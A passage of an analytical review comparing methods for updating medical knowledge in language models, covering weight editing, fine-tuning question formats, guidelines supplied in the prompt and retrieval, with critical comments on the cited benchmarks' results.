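Chen and colleagues contrast these results with the success rates of 90% or more that earlier studies reported for general facts, and attribute the difference to the complexity of medicine. But success on general facts also fell sharply in the *Mirage* study when models wrote their answers freely, so much of the difference may come from stricter testing.

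### Editing in an explanation

The researchers also tried editing longer texts into the weights. In their own method, SGR-Edit (self-generated rationale editing), the model reads the question, the right answer and the textbook explanation, and writes a step-by-step argument for the answer. An ordinary editing method then writes that argument into the weights.

| What goes into the weights | Content for the corneal stain question |
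| --- | --- |
| Bare answer | The name of the stain |
| Textbook explanation | The use of the stain, and the inheritance, onset, signs and microscopic appearance of the disease |
| Self-written rationale | Steps that link the disease to its deposits and the deposits to the stain, then consider the other options |

The next table compares bare answers with self-written rationales on MedMCQA, with Llama 3.1 8B edited one edit at a time. Judging from the percentages, there were about 160 questions of each type, so differences of a few points mean little.

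| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 46.6% → 66.5% | 41.6% → 50.3% | 70.8% → 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% → 52.8% | 29.6% → 44.7% | 61.6% → 66.7% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% → 52.0% | 25.2% → 36.4% | 64.8% → 67.1% |
| AnyEdit | 36.6% → 43.5% | 25.5% → 31.7% | 78.9% → 76.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% → 58.4% | 31.2% → 36.6% | 86.7% → 78.9% |

Across the three scores and these five methods, the average gain was 8.6 points on this model, 12.6 on the smaller Llama and 7.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Editing the textbook explanation into the model usually gave results between the two.

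The rationales may help partly because the model has to reason before it answers in the test. With bare-answer edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 62.3% when the model answered at once but 43.9% when it reasoned first. ROME and MEMIT showed similar drops, though LoRA did not. With self-written rationales, AlphaEdit's drop was much smaller, from 64.8% to 58.4%. In one case, the model had to learn that gold is the material dentists use in pure form. After a bare-answer edit with MEMIT, the model's reasoning led it back to its old answer, amalgam. After an edit with a self-written rationale, it chose gold and cited the metal's resistance to corrosion.

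Some of the apparent successes may not come from editing. On Qwen, GRACE scored 23% for efficacy, 32% for generalization and 69% for retention, whichever of the three texts it stored. Chen and colleagues suspect that the scores were identical because GRACE's trigger is narrow. If its memory was never triggered, these are the scores of an unedited Qwen, which should have scored 0%, 0% and 100%. The test after editing shuffles the options of the edited questions and asks the model to reason before answering, and either step could change its answer without any edit.

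The other methods' generalization on Qwen looks poor against a baseline of 32%. It ranged from 24% to 44% even with self-written rationales. Running the unedited model through exactly the same test would show how much of each score came from the edits.

### Whether to trust a rationale from a model that was wrong

In SGR-Edit, a model that has just got a question wrong writes a rationale for the right answer. The prompt includes that answer and the textbook explanation, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. DeepSeek-V3 compared 456 of these rationales with the textbook explanations and flagged six (1.3%) for unsupported claims. Three people also reviewed a subset.

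The riskiest part of a rationale is probably its description of the wrong options, which the textbook explanation may not cover. In one example that Chen and colleagues give with their prompt, the question is which part of a PET scanner records the position of radiation. The explanation describes the coincidence circuit, which is the correct answer, and mentions the photomultiplier tubes. The rationale also describes the scintillator and the collimator, which the explanation never mentions. According to the rationale, the collimator helps to focus the radiation, but a collimator blocks radiation from unwanted directions. An edit based on this rationale would write the mistake into the weights along with the right answer.

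Checking a rationale against the explanation also can't catch errors in the explanation. Chen and colleagues dropped speech and language pathology from MedExQA because its explanations often contradicted the answer key. In one question, the key gave option B while the explanation supported D.

The method also works when another model writes the rationale. In tests with 100 questions per model, rationales written by DeepSeek-V3 led to higher average scores than self-written ones in five of six comparisons. Chen and colleagues still prefer self-written rationales because a hospital could produce them without sending sensitive data to an outside model.

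### Damage after successive edits

LoRA had the highest efficacy and generalization in the table above, but its accuracy fell almost to zero after 50 to 100 edits in a row. After 50 MEMIT edits, both Llama models got every trivia question and school arithmetic problem wrong, and some of their output was random punctuation. Self-written rationales slowed the decline on the medical questions, but damage to other knowledge depended more on the editing method.

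AlphaEdit held up best. After 100 edits, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on arithmetic fell only from 77.9% to 76.5%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the model lost 3.3 points in non-medical subjects but 9.5 points in medical ones. Qwen lost 28.3 points in medical subjects. A developer who checked only general ability after such edits could miss most of the damage.

In the United States, regulators may have to review a change like this to an AI medical device. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can seek approval for specific changes in advance. The manufacturer should describe the changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

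### Retrieving stored edits

*MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original weights unchanged. It stores each edit as a key and a value. The key is a vector that represents the question part of a fact, such as what treats a certain disease. The value is a set of three or eight learned vectors that represent the whole fact, including the new answer.

When a question arrives, the software turns it into a similar list, q, and finds the closest key, k. It then compares that match with a learned threshold, t:

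use the stored edit if q · k > q · t

If the match is close enough, the software places the stored vectors before the question, where they act like extra words in the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. This resembles RAG, except that the stored vectors aren't text that a doctor could read and check.

The main difficulty is that medical questions often look alike. When RECIPE, an earlier method of this kind, was asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, it retrieved an entry about camostat. MedREK matches questions to keys more accurately by encoding both with the same small network. With 100 stored edits on MedCF++, a benchmark mostly about drugs, it retrieved the right entry for 99.7% of the edited questions, but it also retrieved an entry for 5% to 7% of the unrelated questions in three of the tests. The edited model gave the new answer only 78% of the time, so retrieving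 the right edit doesn't guarantee the model will follow it.

Xia and colleagues also built MedVersa, a benchmark covering 20 medical subjects. One question asks for the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency, an inherited disorder. The right answer is biotin, but the edit is meant to make the model answer "thiamine", one of the wrong options. A paraphrase asks for the "therapeutic management" of the same disorder, and an unrelated question asks when infants begin to make purposeful movements.

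The table shows results for Meditron-7B, a medical model, after 100 edits.

| Method | New answer to the edited question | New answer to the paraphrase | Unrelated answers preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| MedREK | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |

MedREK scored almost the same after a single edit, so adding edits did little harm up to that point. But MedVersa measures how well a method controls a model's answers, not how well it corrects errors. Its paraphrases are also much closer to the original questions than MedEditBench's patient scenarios are, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

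The thiamine example also shows that editing can implant a false medical claim as well as correct one.

*MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used wrong answers in the same way to edit models that interpret medical images. With most methods, three general models gave the new answer more than 97% of the time, including when the researchers reworded the question or changed the image. Accuracy on questions that required reasoning from the new answer was only 20% to 62%. *MultiMedBench* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that editing methods generalize poorly in complex clinical workflows.

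### The same updates in four question formats

Ordinary fine-tuning can also teach a model new guidelines, and its success may depend on how the training examples present them. Huang, Quan and colleagues tested this in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), using cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. They asked Qwen3-4B whether current recommendations were correct. When it rejected one, they recorded what it would recommend instead and wrote training questions based on the disagreement.

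Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the same updates into four kinds of question about patients.

- **Short answer:** The model recommends a treatment and explains why it is better than the alternative.
- **Multiple select:** The model chooses every correct option from a list for one patient.
- **Fill in the blank:** The model supplies a missing drug, threshold or decision.
- **Extended matching:** The model matches several similar patients to answers in a shared list.

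Each format had 2,530 training items of similar length, and the researchers used the same LoRA settings for every format. They tested the models on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases based on a US cancer registry. Each case leaves out the cancer's overall stage or one part of its classification, and the model has to work out what is missing. A second test, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations with clinicians to check whether the model has kept its broader medical ability.

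| Update method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | Clinician conversations (score out of 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

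Extended matching did best on all three measures, though its lead over short answers in choosing the stage was only 2.1 points (p = 0.041). The two editing methods greatly reduced the model's score on clinician conversations.

An extended matching item contains 2.7 patients on average, so this format gave the model more practice for the same amount of text. To test whether this explained its lead, Huang and colleagues expanded the other three sets until they contained as many patients. Training on short answers then gave 63.4% accuracy, which cut the lead to 1.4 points but took 2.7 times as much text. Mixing unrelated patients in the matching items lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 62.5%, so the model seems to benefit from comparing similar patients who need different answers.

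The researchers report the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, but those results are hard to accept as independent confirmation. For the unedited model and all eight update methods tested, Llama scores exactly 0.4 points above Qwen on both accuracy in choosing the stage and reasoning. Two different models would almost never produce such uniform differences, so the published table probably contains an error.

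SEER-Bench also doesn't test the individual updates directly. Extended matching raised accuracy by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and by 6.3 points on most of the other cases, where the rules had changed less often. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice with cancer cases in general rather than from replacing outdated facts.

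A benchmark's answers can become outdated too. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on MedGUIDE, which uses guidelines from 2024. Experts found that 92.2% of its liver cancer questions still agreed with the current guideline, but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions did. After training with extended matching, Qwen's MedGUIDE score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer and fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer. The same training raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.8% to 58.4% on the lung cancer cases in SEER-Bench, whose answers follow current rules.

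## Supplying revised clinical guidelines in the prompt

A hospital can put a revised guideline in the prompt instead of the model's weights, so that the model only has to read and apply it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well fourteen models do this with real revisions. The models usually identified the direction of the change but often left out part of the new recommendation.

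### From two guideline versions to one answer

Medical societies reissue their guidelines every few years. Zeng and colleagues started from 3,411 guideline histories and used GPT-5 to find cases where one document directly revised another. GPT-5 then compared the two texts, listed the recommendations that had changed, and checked each change in a separate step. The resulting benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes from 275 guideline lineages (a lineage is the series of versions of one guideline). About a third of the changes add a recommendation. Most of the others remove or replace one, or change a dose, a threshold, a test, a procedure, the patients who qualify or the strength of the advice.

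The researchers set up three conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full evidence | The topic, the old recommendation and an excerpt from the new guideline, with both years | Update the old recommendation |
| Prior only | The topic and the old recommendation, with its year | Give the current recommendation |
| Closed book | The topic | Give the current recommendation |

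GPT-5 judged each full-evidence answer on three yes/no criteria. Revision recognition means the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the change. Clinical correctness means it agrees with the current recommendation. Full incorporation means it contains every clinically important part of the change, such as who qualifies, the dose, and the strength of the recommendation.

A revision to Spanish advice on rectal cancer shows how these can differ. In some patients, the tumour seems to disappear after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Doctors can monitor these patients closely instead of operating, a strategy called watch-and-wait. *SEOM-GEMCAD-TTD clinical guidelines for localized rectal cancer (2021)* (Capdevila, Gómez and colleagues, 2022) advised reserving it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version tells doctors to present it as an option to patients with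 a "well-documented" clinical complete response, meaning roughly that physical examination, endoscopy and MRI find no remaining tumour. The answers below are invented.

| Answer | Recognises the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve watch-and-wait for trials and selected patients. | No | No | No |
| Offer watch-and-wait as an alternative to surgery after chemoradiotherapy. | Yes | No | No |
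| Doctors may consider watch-and-wait after a clinical complete response. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present watch-and-wait as an option to patients with a well-documented clinical complete response. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second answer reflects the change but omits the eligibility condition, so it would also offer watch-and-wait to patients who still have a visible tumour. The condition matters because the strategy carries a risk even for the patients doctors choose for it. Capdevila and colleagues cite an international registry of more than 1,000 such patients, in which the tumour grew back locally within two years in 25.2%. The third answer is safe but weaker than the guideline, under which doctors should present the option.

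### Recognised, correct and complete

Seven of the fourteen models show the range of results with full evidence.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
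| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which is 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.3 for Qwen3-4B. The definitions nearly guarantee the gap they found in every model, because an answer that contains every part of a change must also reflect its direction. Recognition is also easier than it sounds, because the prompt supplies the old recommendation and tells the model to update it, so the model doesn't have to discover that anything has changed.

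Even with an excerpt from the current guideline in its prompt, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave clinically incorrect advice in 8.4% of its answers. Another 13.7% were correct but incomplete, and 77.9% were complete. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 19.8%, 21.7% and 58.5%. These percentages are calculated from the three scores and assume that every complete answer is also correct.

Larger models usually did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly narrowed. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, full incorporation rose by 4.7 points and recognition by 3.2, so the gap shrank by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The gap is also a poor way to rank models. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-14B on every measure but had a wider gap (30.8 points against 29.0) because it improved more on recognition than on full incorporation.

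Medical training didn't solve the problem either, as MedGemma's results show. The GPT-5.6 models clearly led. However, the judge was GPT-5, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company are more likely to share errors.

### Omissions and leftovers

Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the revisions that replaced one recommendation with another, but fully incorporated only 41.1% of them. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, its highest rate for any type of change. This difference is plausible because a replacement requires the model to state the new advice in full as well as withdraw the old. But there were only about 75 revisions of each type, and the differences across all twelve types were not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

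Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 41.5% were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept content from the old guideline. Outdated content can therefore account for at most about one in seven of the incomplete answers. Common errors included missing conditions and the wrong strength of recommendation.

Outdated content was more common when a revision adjusted existing advice than when it added new advice. The rate was 10.7% for changes in strength or certainty, 10.6% for changes that made more patients eligible, and 3.0% for additions. Additions leave little old advice to repeat, so a lower rate would be expected for them.

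The researchers then told Qwen3-4B explicitly to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation.

| Outcome | Standard prompt | Prompt stressing the new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Keeps outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixes old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Fully incorporates the revision | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The first three changes are statistically significant, but the last is not. This makes sense if most incomplete answers come from omission. The instruction specified which document takes precedence, but a model can follow the new guideline throughout and still leave out a condition. Zeng and colleagues didn't try an instruction to include every condition, dose and exception, which would have addressed the problem more directly.

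### How much the strict measure exaggerates

An answer with only a minor omission fails the test of full incorporation, so a low score could overstate the danger. To check this, two surgeons judged 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts and then settled their disagreements. They found that 277 answers recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 were complete. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 were clinically correct.

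These figures aren't estimates for guideline revisions in general. The researchers added 50 cases to the sample from types of revision that interested them, including 20 replacements. The surgeons also specialised in orthopaedics and cardiac surgery, while the guidelines covered many other fields. But the surgeons' judgements are evidence against blaming the result on an overly strict AI judge, because they accepted only 52.0% of the answers as complete, while the AI judge, GPT-5, accepted 57.3% of the same answers.

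The task may have caused some of the omissions, because the prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation and the researchers capped Qwen3-4B's answers at 256 tokens. When the new recommendation was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a complete answer fell by about half, which would lower a rate of 58.5% to roughly 40%. A longer recommendation has more parts to get wrong, and a model that has to be brief must also leave some of them out.

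A second problem is that the prompt included only an excerpt from the new guideline. GPT-5 checked each recommendation against the guideline texts, but didn't check whether the excerpt alone supported every detail. If a condition appeared elsewhere in the document, the model could have included it only from memory. Comparing a sample of the omissions with the excerpts would show how often this happened.

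The experiment also used only one prompt wording for each revision. It measures whether models apply a correction, but not whether they would apply it the same way if a doctor worded the request differently.

### What models say without the new guideline

Zeng and colleagues report no accuracy scores for the prior-only and closed-book conditions, so their results don't show how much the excerpt improved the answers. Their nearest substitute uses the old recommendation as a baseline. For 90.2% of revisions, Qwen3-4B's answer shared more words with the new recommendation than the old recommendation did. The answers therefore moved toward the new advice, but the model might already have known some of it without the excerpt.

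Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested what models know about guidelines without giving them the text. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between guideline versions, from the same collection of guideline histories that ChronoEvo uses. Each question names a guideline and its year. The options are the current advice, the outdated advice, two other plausible answers and "I do not know".

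GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. The researchers suggest that models learn new advice less well because it appears in fewer documents at first.

They also changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and fatty liver disease, and asks how to apply the Korean obesity guideline. Under the 2022 version, she isn't obese because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 version, doctors also consider waist size or body fat, so the answer is clinical obesity. The two questions differ by one digit, and a model that treated them as paraphrases would give both the same answer and get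 one wrong. Across the models tested, accuracy on the older versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones.

In a further test, models had to accept or reject the old and the new advice as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from old to new at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no clear pattern in 78.2%. Like "strict" accuracy, this scoring compounds small error rates. With 54 answers per case, a model that gave the expected answer 98% of the time would get them all right in about a third of cases if its errors were independent. The expected pattern also requires the model to accept the old advice for every year before the update, apparently including years before any guideline contained it, so a model that correctly rejected the advice for those years would look inconsistent.

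### Rejecting outdated advice

A model that has the current advice may still fail to reject the old advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriftMedQA, which pairs 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with altered versions. Each model had to endorse or reject the advice in short clinical scenarios.

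GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice, which implies that it endorsed both versions of the same recommendation in at least half of the pairs. Qwen 2.5 72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. A general tendency to say yes would produce this pattern. Ministral-8B, one of the smallest models tested, rejected the most altered advice, at 80%.

The researchers call the altered versions "pseudo-outdated" because they invented the changes. A model can't have learned an invented threshold from an old guideline, so endorsing one shows that the model failed to spot wrong advice, not that its knowledge is out of date. About a quarter of the pairs are also less contradictory than the rest because they differ only in the strength of the recommendation. "Should recommend" and "may consider", for example, can both be true of the same treatment.

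Wu and colleagues then tried retrieval from a collection of the 195 current recommendations. The search found the right one for 92% of the scenarios. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With p for an answer's probability now and p₀ for its probability before training, DPO minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p/p₀) for the preferred answer − log(p/p₀) for the rejected answer])

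Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds. The loss falls when the current advice becomes more probable relative to the outdated advice, so training teaches the model which advice to reject as well as which to accept.

The contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which a model endorsed both versions, out of those in which it endorsed at least one. For Llama 3 8B, this rate was 45% at first, 43% after DPO, 70% with retrieval, and 26% with both methods. Ministral-8B's rate was 34% at first, 40% with retrieval, and 10% with both methods.

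Retrieval alone may have made these two models worse because the retrieved text closely resembled the altered advice. If a scenario proposes a threshold of 7.0% and the retrieved guideline gives 6.5%, a model that overlooks the difference may treat the guideline as support for 7.0%. DPO seems to have made the models sensitive to such differences. But the scenarios were based on the same 195 pairs used for training, so the result doesn't show that the models would reject outdated advice on a new subject.

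### Searching for the right document

Zeng and colleagues gave each model the relevant excerpt, and Wu and colleagues searched a small collection that contained only current advice. In practice, the software has to find the guideline among many others. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni.

| Model and tools | Questions on the current version | Questions on the older version |
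| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped most with older versions, where the models knew least, but even GPT-5 with ToolUniverse got nearly half of those questions wrong. (The unaided scores are higher than in the main test, which also shuffled and relabelled the options.)

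Guan and colleagues describe in detail one failure, on a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attribute to conflicting information from other search results. The error may have a simpler cause. According to their log, the tool returned the guideline's abstract, which doesn't mention follow-up, so the model didn't see the recommendation it needed.

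Huang and colleagues also tested two retrieval methods in their study of cancer guidelines. These raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in choosing the cancer stage by only about 2 points, compared with 7 for the best fine-tuning. One method lowered the score on conversations with clinicians by 28% and the other by 21%, though the two editing methods lowered it much more. A developer could avoid this loss by turning retrieval off for such conversations.

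Even a perfect search can return documents that disagree. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease that found only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent. According to *ClinicBot* (2026), medical retrieval systems typically treat all the evidence they find equally. ClinicBot instead prioritizes some evidence and checks that readers can trace each answer to its source. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that searches for conflicts and records them before answering.

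A model that always trusts the prompt would follow a mistaken document as faithfully as a new guideline. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang (2026) found that fine-tuned biomedical models did well partly because they could use correct documents while resisting incorrect ones. ChronoEvo tests only the ability to use correct documents, since its new evidence always comes from the later guideline.

### What a document offers that an edit does not

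A doctor can read a guideline document supplied in the prompt and see its title and date, but cannot read an edit to the model's weights. A hospital can also correct or withdraw the document for every later conversation without retraining the model or risking damage to its other knowledge. Wu and colleagues list these advantages along with the drawbacks, which include maintaining the document collection and waiting for a search before each answer.

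A visible source helps only if someone compares it with the answer. An answer could cite the 2025 guideline correctly but wrongly offer watch-and-wait to every patient after chemoradiotherapy. A doctor who checked only the citation would miss this error, as with the framed questions that Yun and colleagues tested.

Supplying a revised guideline in the prompt leaves the old advice in the model's weights. This makes the update easy to reverse, but the model may return to the old advice whenever the search for the new guideline fails. The newest document also isn't always the right one. A doctor reviewing a 2022 decision about a patient with rectal cancer needs the 2021 guideline, and a system that always supplied the latest version would give the doctor advice that didn't exist when the decision was made.
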